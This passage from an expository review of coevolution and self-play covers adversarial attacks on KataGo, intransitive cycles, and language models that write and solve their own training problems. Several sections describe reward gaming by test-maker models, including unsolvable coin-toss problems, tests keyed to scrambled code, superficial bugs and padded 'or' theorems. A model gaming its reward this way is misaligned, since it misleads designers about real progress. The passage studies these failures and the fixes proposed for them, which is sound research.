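KataGo's developer explained in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that these groups are rare in self-play, so KataGo has too little data to learn them, and what it learns from other fights doesn't carry over well. Both players in a self-play game have the same blind spot, so neither has much reason to aim for a position that exposes it. KataGo seems never to have learned this skill, rather than to have learned and then forgotten it.

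The obvious remedy is to add the missing positions to training. In December 2022 the developer began using handwritten examples as starting positions for 0.08% of KataGo's training games, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* reported that KataGo's evaluation of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. KataGo also became very good at beating the original adversary.

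Tseng and colleagues then continued training that adversary against the updated KataGo, and its win rate rose from 0% back to 92%. This took 8% of the computation used for the defense. The developer added more examples, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. A further adversary, which exploited an unrelated blind spot, won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at a lower search setting.

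Their second defense was close to strict coevolution. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo partly against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo. With modest search, each version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The training data still included every earlier round, which probably explains why forgetting wasn't a problem.

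In Miconi's terms this was historical progress but not global progress. The last adversary won 42% of its games against the last KataGo at 65,536 search steps. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 steps, using less than 5% of the defender's computation, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. Nearly all of these adversaries used variations on the same ring-shaped group. The variations look minor to a human player, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time.

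Another possible cause was KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small local patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but a retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since playing only against a copy of itself may discourage a program from exploring, but they don't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

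*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs significantly reduced the original adversary's success rate from 70.44%. The later version, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), describes a test of 720 games from 24 openings. But this was an existing adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy, and that all three of their own defenses failed only when someone trained a new adversary against them.

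KataGo is still very hard to beat by ordinary means. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a match against it by two games to one, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. By contrast, an adversary that loses to amateurs had beaten the 2022 version of KataGo without a handicap.

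### When specializing is acceptable

Whether KataGo's blind spot counts as a failure depends on the solution concept. KataGo does extremely well on average against the people and programs it normally meets, but poorly in the worst case. Cartlidge makes a similar point about biology. He thinks it is generally a mistake to call a species overspecialized, because nature has no designer whose aims the species could fall short of.

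Specializing makes sense if the designer knows which opponents the candidate will face. The DeepSeek results above show how sure the designer would need to be. Let p be the share of future games against opponents like the seen ones. ShinkaEvolve's strategies would win more games than FAMOU's only if

0.780p + 0.342(1 − p) > 0.743p + 0.617(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 88%. Even that takes ShinkaEvolve's small lead on seen opponents at face value.

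The calculation also assumes that p stays the same once the candidate is in use. That's reasonable for a program that sorts the lists produced by one particular machine, because the lists won't change in response to the program's weaknesses. It is much less reasonable when opponents can search the candidate for weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. They may then exploit a weakness in every game, even if it almost never comes up in ordinary play.

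A designer can also keep several specialists. Cartlidge notes that methods that preserve variety can produce a population whose members together handle many opponents, though each handles only a few. This works if the user can tell which opponent is coming and choose the right specialist in time. Otherwise, the user needs a single candidate that can handle them all.

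## Intransitive contests, cycling and stagnation

A specialist that beats a better all-rounder can mislead selection even with only two players. With three players, the results can also form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Contests that allow this, such as rock-paper-scissors, are called intransitive. A population that keeps switching to whatever beats its current opponents may go round the circle forever, winning at every step without getting better.

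### The third number game

The third game in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* produces such circles. As in the second game, each player has several numbers and the goal is to be high on all of them. But the program compares two players on the dimension where they differ least, and the player with the higher number on that dimension wins.

Two dimensions are enough for a circle. Take A = (1, 6), B = (4, 5) and C = (2, 4):

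| Contest | Gap on first number | Gap on second number | Deciding comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 1 | second: 6 against 5 | A |
| B against C | 2 | 1 | second: 5 against 4 | B |
| C against A | 1 | 2 | first: 2 against 1 | C |

The totals are 7 for A, 9 for B and 6 for C, so B is best by the external standard but loses to A.

Suppose a population starts at B and always adopts whichever of the three beats the current one. It moves from B to A, then to C, then back to B, and its total goes from 9 to 7 to 6 and back to 9. Every move is a win, so someone who saw only the wins and losses could not tell that two of the three moves lower the total.

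A mixed population has the same problem. If 60% of the opponents are B, 20% are A and 20% are C, and a tie counts as 0, then A has a subjective fitness of 0.6, while B and C have 0.2 each. Selection increases A's share, even though B has the higher total. If the three are equally common, each scores a third and the gradient disappears.

Noble reports that objective fitness can fall in the version with ten numbers, and he stresses that this is not genetic drift. Drift sets in when scores are equal, but here they differ, and A leaves more copies than B because it wins. If every individual had the same chance of reproducing, a decline caused by drift would continue, but A would lose its advantage over B. Remedies for disengagement therefore don't help much here.

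### When winning adds up to progress

Intransitive contest results don't necessarily make the search cycle. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analyzed the simplest case they could think of. A single player consists of two numbers, with no upper limit on either. The program mutates the player at random and keeps the mutant if it beats the original.

The player's path depends on the average winning step, which is the average of all the mutations that would beat the current player. In the games that Funes and Pujals studied, only the differences between players matter, so this average is the same wherever the player is. After n accepted mutations, the player has moved about n times the average step, while the random deviation from that path grows with the square root of n.

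In the third number game, a winning step increases both numbers on average. The smaller of the two changes decides the contest, so in a winning mutant the smaller change is always an increase. The larger change has no effect on the result, so it is as likely to be a decrease as an increase and cancels out over many steps.

For example, suppose mutations are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. Half of the winning mutations raise the total, by 0.85 on average, and the other half lower it, by 0.35 on average. The net gain is about 0.25 per accepted mutation. After 100 accepted mutations the total has risen by about 25, with a standard deviation of about 7, and after 10,000 by about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 66. If the higher total always won, the gain would be 0.60 per step, so intransitivity more than halves the speed of progress here but doesn't stop it. A, B and C still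 form a circle, but a player at B can also move to many other winners, such as (5, 7).

Other rules give worse results. If the winning steps point in directions that cancel exactly, the player wanders at random. Funes and Pujals consider this very unlikely, because it requires a perfectly balanced game. Their "deceptive" games are worse still. If mutants to the northeast and southeast win but mutants due east lose, a series of winning steps takes the player due east, to a place where it loses to its own ancestors, and this loss becomes more certain the longer the search runs.

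Picking the winner of a tournament among many mutants gets around the deception, because it favors the largest group of winning directions. It doesn't help in balanced games, and neither does requiring each mutant to beat several previous champions. (Funes and Pujals have full proofs of these results only for games with three sectors of winning directions.)

Suppose also that neither number can exceed 10 and the player has reached (9.9, 9.9). The mutant (10, 9.2) beats it, because the smaller gap is on the first number, but the total falls from 19.8 to 19.2. Few mutants can improve both numbers, because each number has only 0.1 left to gain, so most winning mutations make the player worse. Funes and Pujals show that the search gets close to the best player but never reaches it. They suggest that smaller mutations near the limit might solve this.

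This may partly explain the decline that Noble describes. The number of dimensions probably matters too. If every number changes by a random amount of up to 1 in either direction, a winning mutation raises the total by 1/3 on average when there are two numbers, but only by 1/11 when there are ten, because nine of the ten changes have no effect on the contest.

So intransitivity permits cycling but does not entail it. However, the analysis is less reassuring for real games, where the rule for winning can vary between regions. If the average winning step points north in one region and west in another, the population can end up moving in a circle.

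### Predators and prey

Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, found a cycle of this kind in simulated robots. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast, but it had only short-range infrared sensors, with blind spots toward the rear on both sides. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 steps, and otherwise the prey won. Populations of 100 predators and 100 prey evolved for 100 generations, and each individual faced the best opponents from the previous ten generations.

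In all ten runs, the predators switched between chasing the prey and waiting to ambush it. The prey switched between staying still near a wall and running around the arena. The four strategies form a loop:

- Chasing beats staying still, because the prey often notices the predator too late.
- Running beats chasing, because the prey is faster.
- Ambushing beats running, because the prey eventually comes close.
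- Staying still beats ambushing, because neither robot approaches the other.

In the best run, prey first adopted running at generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98. Predators adopted the ambush at generation 10, abandoned it 28 generations later, and returned to it at generation 57. When Nolfi and Floreano tested the champions of each generation against the champions of all generations, their average performance over the ten runs didn't improve with time.

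The loop simplifies the observed pattern. The strategies are broad classes, each wins only with some probability, and the predators' behavior varied continuously between chasing and ambushing. But the prey's two strategies were clearly separate, and the return to earlier behavior is easy to see.

Some prey moved in small circles and ran only when they detected a predator. This strategy could in principle beat both chasing and ambushing, but it often failed because the predator came from a blind spot. Nolfi and Floreano therefore gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view. Both populations then improved substantially over the generations, with the same method of selecting opponents as before. Nolfi and Floreano think that the original prey couldn't refine their escapes beyond a certain point, so they could respond to a good predator only by switching strategy. If so, the cycle depended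 on the prey's sensors as well as on the rules of the contest.

Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, ran a smaller version on physical robots, with 20 individuals per side and 25 generations, which took about 40 hours. They saw only one oscillation in the scores, too few to establish a repeating cycle. But they did see predators lose the ability to avoid walls during a few generations when they caught prey too quickly to need it. When the prey went back to moving quickly along the walls, predators that missed them crashed.

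### Irregular cycles

The period of a cycle can vary. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations to play rock-paper-scissors against each other. The best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, but whenever one side favors paper, the other side gains by playing more scissors.

In the first experiment, three numbers set a player's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, so a small mutation changed its behavior slightly. The populations cycled regularly, about every 40 generations. In population B, for example, the best player went from always playing paper at generation 120, through rock and scissors, and back to paper around generation 165.

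In the second experiment, each player was a small machine that chose its next move based on its opponent's last one. Mutations now tended to change behavior either drastically or not at all, so the right response could take a long time to appear. The cycle still existed, but its timing varied and it sometimes skipped a step. "A plays paper" usually followed "B plays rock", but in two of eight cases "B plays rock" had not come first.

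Disengagement caused some of the irregularity. At generation 48, every member of population A was playing scissors and every member of population B was playing rock, so all of A's members had the same score. Paper would have beaten rock, but a mutant in A that played rock could draw, which was enough for it to spread.

In a third experiment, Cartlidge and Bullock turned selection off. The populations still returned to old strategies by chance, but in no particular order, and knowing what one population was playing didn't help to predict the other. These two features distinguish drift from irregular cycling, although the plots researchers usually use to spot cycles can look similar for both. Cartlidge and Bullock expect irregular cycles to be the more common kind, which seems right, since few practical problems have a mutation available for every counter-strategy.

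### Circles in the results and the gap in fitness

Richter's *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* separates two meanings of intransitivity. Static intransitivity is a property of the game, in which three players beat one another in a circle. Coevolutionary intransitivity is a mismatch during the search, in which subjective fitness ranks candidates, or successive versions of one candidate, differently from objective fitness. Counting the circles in a table of results may therefore reveal little about how badly selection goes wrong.

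In one of his examples, a player's rating rises from 1600 to 1630 to 1642 while its score in successive rounds falls from 4 to 3 to 1. If the rating is the objective measure, selection by score would be wrong about the player at both steps. By the same test, the cycle from B to A to C and back to B has two mismatches and one match, because the new player wins at every step but the total rises at only one.

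Richter simulated tournaments in which every player played every other player. A fixed share of the games had random results, and the higher-rated player won the rest. He used each player's score in the current round as its subjective fitness. For objective fitness, he used either the player's rating, which he updated after each round as in chess, or its average score over many rounds.

More randomness produced more circles, but at any given level of randomness, the number of circles was almost unrelated to the players' scores, ratings or long-run averages. Richter concludes that static intransitivity seems to have little influence on either kind of fitness. One of his measures of mismatch, the difference between the two rankings within a round, didn't depend on the number of circles. Another, which follows each player over time, rose with the number of circles when the rating was the objective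 measure and few results were random.

The simulation supports treating the two kinds of intransitivity separately, but it is weak evidence that circles are harmless. Its players didn't evolve, so no population could follow a circle from one strategy to the next. The extra circles also came from chance results and tended to disappear in the next round, unlike the permanent circle in rock-paper-scissors.

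### Stable mediocrity

A search can also stagnate without cycling. Coevolution is supposed to free candidates from local optima by changing the tests, as Hillis's parasites seem to have done, but this fails if the tests are stuck too. Suppose candidates win half their contests, any small change to a candidate lowers its win rate to 40%, and any small change to a test raises the candidates' win rate to 60%. Neither side gains from a small change, even if a larger one would let candidates win 90% of the time.

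During stagnation, selection still works, unlike after disengagement, but it removes anything new. Ficici and Pollack described this danger in 1998. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites them on how hard it is to avoid both the collapse of one side and a stable equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, asked why self-play had avoided this in backgammon after producing brittle players in many other games. They started with a neural network whose weights were all zero, played it against a slightly mutated copy, and kept the copy if it won more than half the games. The networks improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity".

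They blamed noise for this decline. Backgammon involves so much luck that a worse challenger often won a short match and replaced a good champion. They called this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who was heavyweight champion for nine months. To prevent it, they played games in pairs with the same dice rolls and moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way toward a successful challenger's. They also raised the standard for success over time, from three wins out of four to seven out of eight. If games were independent, a challenger with a 45% chance of winning each one would pass the first test 24% of the time and the second 2%.

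The resulting network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that had learned from human experts' preferences. Ten more runs with the same schedule produced only one competitive player. When Pollack and Blair instead raised the standard each time challengers were winning too often, all ten runs succeeded.

So the slump was not a stable state, but Pollack and Blair thought self-play could produce one. A learner may keep playing the same kinds of games and never enter the positions that would expose its weaknesses. A small group of champions that beat one another in a circle might also block progress for a while. Pollack and Blair suggested that backgammon avoids this because the dice force players into varied positions and can reverse the likely outcome even late in the game. Their explanation is plausible, but success in one game can't show which of its features mattered.

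They also mention the opposite possibility, that circles are unstable enough to keep any small group from remaining dominant. They add that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can converge on optimal play if the designer uses it appropriately. The robot example shows that selecting the current winners isn't always enough.

### Separating the cyclic part and damping it

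One way to see how much of a game is cyclic is to rate each player by its average result and check which results the differences in rating explain. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A, B and C each win once and lose once, so they all have a rating of 0, and their results don't reflect their totals of 7, 9 and 6. If we add D = (0, 0), which loses to all three, D averages −0.75 and the others average 0.25, counting each player's tie with itself. The difference of 1 exactly explains D's losses, but the ratings don't explain the cycle among A, B and C. Selection can therefore remove D, but after that it can act only on the results in the cycle.

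Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, developed a more general description for symmetric zero-sum games. They write such a game as a sum of copies of one simple game, the disc game, in which each player is a point on a plane. When (x₁, x₂) meets (y₁, y₂), the first player's payoff is

x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

A player therefore beats anyone less than half a turn counterclockwise from it around the center. Rock, paper and scissors are three points spaced evenly around a circle. The same formula can describe an ordinary ranking. If players with ratings r and s are at (r, 1) and (s, 1), the payoff is r − s, so the higher-rated player always wins.

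With a single disc, if all the players lie on one side of a line through the center, the one furthest clockwise beats everyone and takes over. If they surround the center, the population keeps cycling. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that under the standard equation for selection without mutation, the strategies' shares behave like linked oscillators and repeatedly return arbitrarily close to their starting values.

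Averaging the population over time can still be useful. In zero-sum games, the long-run average approaches an equilibrium for a broad class of learning rules, even if the population itself never does. In rock-paper-scissors, a designer who averaged over many full cycles would get close to a third of each move, while one who took the final champion might get a player that always plays paper. But real runs have finite populations and mutation, and candidates and tests often have different roles, so the theory doesn't apply directly.

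Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, try to steer the population itself toward equilibrium. Each side keeps a reference individual called the marker. A candidate's fitness combines its results against the other side's marker with its average result against a sample of current opponents. The program replaces a marker only when a new one meets certain conditions, so part of the fitness measure stays the same while the opponents change.

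They tested this on rock-paper-scissors and on larger games of the same type, and measured how far the final strategies were from equilibrium. These are the changes in that distance over a run, worked out from their results:

| Strategies in the game | With the marker | Same search without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −99% | +12% |
| 100 | −62% | +8% |
| 1,000 | −4% | +1% |

The marker clearly helped in the two smaller games, where the ordinary search ended further from equilibrium than it had started. With 1,000 strategies it made little difference. A method that builds a set of strategies, each a response to the earlier ones, finished about ten times closer to equilibrium. Two other existing methods also did better in the three-strategy game. So a fixed reference can damp a cycle, but the evidence that it works in large games is weak.

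### Cycles and diversity

Eliminating every intransitive cycle may not be desirable. If no strategy beats all the others, none can take over permanently, so several may coexist. Cartlidge and Bullock describe a natural example in side-blotched lizards. Aggressive orange-throated males overpower blue-throated males, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated males, and yellow-throated males sneak matings in the orange-throated males' large territories.

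Laird and Schamp (2016) report in *Competitive intransitivity, population interaction structure, and strategy coexistence* that intransitive competition helps strategies coexist, both in rock-paper-scissors and in communities with more strategies. Earlier work had found that this effect depends strongly on whether individuals compete mainly with their neighbors or with the whole population.

Intransitivity can also generate variety. In *Emerging Diversity in a Population of Evolving Intransitive Dice* (2022), each agent's genome is the set of numbers on a die's sides. Three dice with the sides 2, 4, 9; 1, 6, 8; and 3, 5, 7 all have an average of 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times out of nine. In the model, new species split off from existing ones while still in contact with the rest of the ecosystem.

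This kind of diversity could help with overspecialisation, but only if the strategies coexist. Nolfi and Floreano's populations tended to converge on one strategy and then switch to another, so they had much less variety at any moment than over a whole run. The ecological models measure how many strategies survive, not how good they are by any external standard.

Floreano and colleagues question whether cycling is a failure at all. After the early generations, they argue, the best robots are nearly always optimal against their current opponents, so "the optimum is always now". They would rather judge evolution by how quickly a population can adapt. Nolfi and Floreano similarly suggest that simple strategies that are easy to modify may sometimes serve a lineage better than complex general ones. That makes sense for a population that keeps evolving, but a designer who stops the run and keeps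 one predator will have a robot that either chases or ambushes, and prey can learn which of the two to expect.

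## Test makers rewarded for difficulty

The robots in those experiments earned fitness only by winning. That rule works poorly when one language model writes problems for another, because the first model could win every time by writing unsolvable problems, and the second would learn nothing from them. Designers therefore reward the first model for writing problems of suitable difficulty.

The test maker is the model that writes the problems, and the candidate is the solver, the model that tries to solve them. The designer wants the solver to be good at mathematics or programming in general, and the test maker's problems are only practice for that.

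### One round of self-play

Both models usually start as copies of the same language model, so researchers call the arrangement self-play. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a round for programming problems:

1. The test maker writes a short program and an input for it. The program might add up the even numbers in a list, with the input 3, 4, 7, 10.
2. A computer runs the program to get the correct answer, here 14. If the program crashes, the problem is thrown out.
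3. A filter decides whether the problem enters the training pool.
4. The solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output. It usually makes several attempts, often eight.
5. Both models receive rewards, and training adjusts their internal numbers (weights) to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

The reward in training serves the same purpose as subjective fitness, although training changes a model gradually instead of discarding low scorers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a single model to both make and solve the tests. R-Zero uses two models and trains them in turn, freezing one while it trains the other.

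Rewarding the solver for correct answers is simple, but deciding what to reward the test maker for is much harder.

### A reward that peaks at one half

Many training methods compare the solver's attempts at a problem with one another. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the problem has no effect. A common reward for the test maker avoids both extremes:

r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

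Here p is the solver's pass rate, the share of its attempts that are correct. The test maker's reward is 1 if the solver succeeds on four of eight attempts, 0.5 if it succeeds on two or six, and 0 if it succeeds on none or all eight. Reduced virulence with v = 0.5 has a similar shape. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives this formula for R-Zero, but there p is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. Absolute Zero uses a reward of 1 − p instead, so harder problems are rewarded more. *SPICE* (2025) objects that this confuses difficulty with learning value.

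But a pass rate of one half doesn't guarantee learning value either. Suppose a problem reads "A coin was tossed. Did it land heads or tails?" and the answer key was filled in at random. The solver can only guess, so p = 1/2 and

r = 1 − 2|1/2 − 1/2| = 1

which is the highest possible reward. With only eight attempts, the measured pass rate varies by luck and the average reward falls to about 0.73. But a worthwhile problem with a true pass rate of one half averages 0.73 too, so the reward can't tell them apart.

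Over a long run, coin tosses even earn more than worthwhile problems. Once the solver learns to pass a worthwhile kind of problem 90% of the time, that kind earns only 0.2. The solver never gets better at guessing coin tosses, so new ones keep earning the maximum.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, described how this could happen in software. Their system trains one model both to insert bugs into real programs and to repair them. When the model inserts a bug, it also supplies the tests used to judge the repair. Such a test could pass at random. Requiring tests to be repeatable wouldn't help much, because a test could compute its result from a scrambled version of the solver's code. The same code would then always get the same result, but the solver still couldn't predict it.

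This argument was theoretical, and Wei and colleagues think even a very capable model might not find the trick if it lacked awareness of its own situation. They observed a milder problem, in which the inserted bugs became superficial one-line changes when the instructions were plain. Self-play with better instructions raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repair tasks, by 10.4 points.

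They also describe a "tunnel-vision" test maker. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the test maker can keep the pass rate on target forever just by adding digits. These problems are genuine, unlike the coin toss, but they train one narrow skill. Wei and colleagues recommend basing problems on large and varied real data, and keeping the test maker close to its initial behavior.

### Theorems that are hard but pointless

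Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for much longer than earlier work and saw the quality of the problems decline. They used theorem proving in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs. The compiler accepts only valid proofs, which rules out coin tosses as problems, but it can't check whether a theorem was worth proving.

The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. In each round the solver attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem the solver had never proved, the test maker wrote a related one that was meant to be easier, and the solver attempted that eight times too. The test maker earned nothing if all eight attempts at the new theorem failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise it earned a difficulty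 reward of 1 − p.

When the test maker was rewarded only for difficulty, it increasingly wrote theorems with long conclusions that joined many statements with "or". Eventually nearly all its theorems had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the real ones, and the average conclusion was almost ten times as long. The solver had many more theorems of usable difficulty to train on, but they didn't help it prove more of the real ones.

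Bailey and colleagues then added a third role, the guide. It is another copy of the starting model, and it stays frozen while the others train. The guide rates each new theorem's relevance to the unsolved one from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also rates redundancy, which is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. The score is

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

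with a minimum of 0, and it is automatically 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. The program multiplies the score by the difficulty reward. Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so the difficulty reward is 0.75. With a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises, the guide score is 6 and the total is 4.5. If the conclusion were a string of unrelated alternatives, the total would be 0.

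Multiplying matters here. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, train models to use software tools, and they also combine a difficulty reward with a rating of whether the problem makes sense. But they add the two, so an incoherent problem with a pass rate near one half still earns half the maximum. (They do filter the problems again before training the solver on them.)

Bailey and colleagues estimated where each Lean run would level off by fitting a curve to the share of the 3,323 theorems proved so far. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of 1.6 points, or about 53 theorems. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this one isn't much larger than the uncertainty. But the run with the guide was ahead at every point in training, so the benefit is probably real, though small.

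Showing the test maker the unsolved theorems seems to have mattered more. Without the guide, self-play did clearly better than ordinary training on the 3,323 theorems if the test maker saw the unsolved ones, despite the strange conclusions, but no better if it didn't. A frozen test maker's results fell between these two, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote.

The full system's ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary training. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. But the solver had practiced on those theorems for many rounds, so this doesn't show that it was the better prover in general.

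The guide's success in removing the "or" conclusions is also less impressive than it sounds, because its instructions explicitly penalize strings of "or" clauses. Bailey and colleagues wrote those instructions after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems and noted their flaws. A longer run might produce a flaw that nobody had listed. They expect that the guide, too, will have to learn if self-play is to solve the hardest problems.

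### Problems that only look different

A test maker can also write sensible problems and keep repeating them. To prevent this, R-Zero penalizes problems that share a lot of wording with others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty fell during training even as the problems became more repetitive.

One reason is that the penalty covers only the current batch, so a problem from an earlier round can return without being penalized. They call this the local diversity illusion.

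The other reason, the surface diversity illusion, is that differently worded problems can require the same skill. One problem might ask how many rabbits there are on a farm where the chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs. Another might ask how many cars there are among 35 cars and motorcycles with 94 wheels in total. Both can be solved with the equations x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94.

Their system, R-Diverse, has a fix for each:

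- A memory stores the problems from all earlier rounds. The test maker pays a penalty if a new problem is too similar to the closest stored one, or to the stored problems on average. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training set, to reduce forgetting.
- To compare skills rather than wording, a coding model turns each problem into a short program with neutral variable names, and the system measures how similar the programs are. The farm and the car park become nearly the same program.

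These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

| Model size | System | Before training | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| 4 billion | R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion | R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| 8 billion | R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

With the smaller model, R-Zero lost almost everything it had gained. Repetition probably explains only part of this loss, since R-Zero's answer labels also become less accurate over time. But removing the memory fix from R-Diverse lowered its final score from 52.6 to 49.6, and going back to comparing wording lowered it to 50.5, so both fixes seem to help.

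The steady rise from round to round is less certain. The smaller model's average rose by 0.95 points between rounds 3 and 4, but its score on one small exam, AIME 2025, jumped from 6.3 to 16.0. Without that exam, the average would have fallen.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether new problems duplicated earlier ones. For R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, while for R-Diverse it fell from 59% to 53%. They instructed GPT-4o to answer "duplicate" when in doubt and to count any two problems that use the same technique as duplicates, so the percentages are probably too high, and the opposite trends are more informative.

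In every round, the current R-Diverse solver passed between 47% and 51% of the new problems. This is the Red Queen effect again, since the test maker is rewarded for keeping the pass rate there whether or not the solver improves. Testing solvers on problems from different rounds gives a better measure of progress. The pass rate on the first round's problems rose from 47.5% before training to 60.5% for the final solver. The solver from round 1 passed 55% of the first round's problems but only 41% of the fifth round's. The solver therefore got better at old problems while the new ones got harder, so both sides made historical progress.

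### Populations of teachers and students

Problems can also become too easy. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to both write and solve problems, as in Absolute Zero, and the programs it wrote became simpler until it could solve nearly all of them. By step 100, some only multiplied a number by three. This likely happened because the same weights earned both rewards, and the solver reliably earns reward on easy problems.

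PopuLoRA replaces the single model with four test makers, called teachers, and four solvers, called students. To save memory, all eight share one frozen language model, and each has its own small set of additional weights. For a valid problem, a teacher earns 1 − p, where p is its matched student's pass rate, but it earns nothing if the student never succeeds. Teachers and students have skill ratings based on their results against each other, and the program favors evenly matched pairs. Every ten steps, it replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each side with altered or combined copies of higher-rated members.

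Over 200 steps, the lead in these contests alternated as teachers wrote problems that were too hard for the students, the students caught up, and the teachers pulled ahead again. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call this an arms race and note that the teachers' programs also became longer and more complex.

Neither observation shows that the students improved. The lead could alternate in the same way if both sides were standing still, and the Lean theorems also became more complex as they became less useful. Benchmarks from outside the system would settle the matter, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran them only on the final models. They can't show whether the students got better with each swing, only where they ended up:

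| System | Recent programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | School word problems (GSM8K) | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.3 | 83.8 | 38.8 |
| One model in both roles | 16.5 | 85.6 | 42.3 |
| One teacher, one student | 17.3 | 89.5 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers, four students | 27.4 | 84.6 | 45.5 |
| Eight teachers, eight students (100 steps) | 20.9 | 86.8 | 42.5 |

The last three rows give the students' scores. The paper's text says that the population of four and four beat the single model on every benchmark, but its full table shows the single model ahead on GSM8K and AIME 2024. In that table, the single model's average also has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, as large as the gap between the two averages.

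One teacher and one student did as well on average as four of each, so most of the gain seems to come from separating the two roles. The larger population was much better at programming contests but worse at school word problems.

The teachers' scores make the arms-race explanation harder to accept. In the population of four teachers and four students, the teachers averaged 44.9, almost as much as the students, although they were rewarded only for writing problems, not solving them. If solving ever harder problems were the main cause of the improvement, the students should have scored much higher than the teachers.

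### Old failures and new ones

Loss of gradient still occurs in almost the same form. In one of the Lean experiments, a different training method made the solver's attempts at each theorem nearly identical. Pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the test maker gets no reward, so it had no signal to learn from. Self-play then did no better than the same training method without a test maker.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) try to keep the test maker's reward from collapsing by using three solvers and rewarding the test maker when the solvers disagree. If two always answer 12 and the third always answers 15, each is certain, but the problem still earns a reward. This method scored 1.34 points higher than R-Zero on competition mathematics and 0.60 lower on school problems. But the test maker had an extra round of training, and R-Zero's usual reward hadn't collapsed in the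 single round they studied, so the experiment doesn't show that disagreement prevents a collapse.

The evidence for cycling is weaker. Li and colleagues describe R-Zero's repetition as cycling between rounds, and their memory is a kind of archive. But the share of duplicates would also rise if the test maker just kept repeating a few problems. Evidence of a cycle would have to show kinds of problem disappearing and later returning. PopuLoRA's alternating lead has the same limitation, because it shows which side was winning but not whether either side had returned to an old strategy.

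Language models have more freedom as test makers than their predecessors had. Hillis's parasites and the opponents in the number game can be too easy, too hard or too similar, but they always measure the skill that the designer cares about. A language model can write a problem that is difficult for a reason unrelated to that skill, or one that looks new only because its wording has changed, and a reward based on the pass rate can't detect either flaw.

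*CompassPlay* (2026) therefore bases the test maker's reward on how training on a problem would change the solver's weights. The closer the direction of this change is to the one produced by training on a set of reference problems, the higher the reward. A coin toss should get a low reward, since learning to guess heads has no consistent relation to solving the reference problems. Compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, this reward raised scores by 1.5 points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics. But the programming version needs reference problems with known solutions, which Absolute Zero was designed to do without.

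## Learned judges and self-written tests that give wrong verdicts

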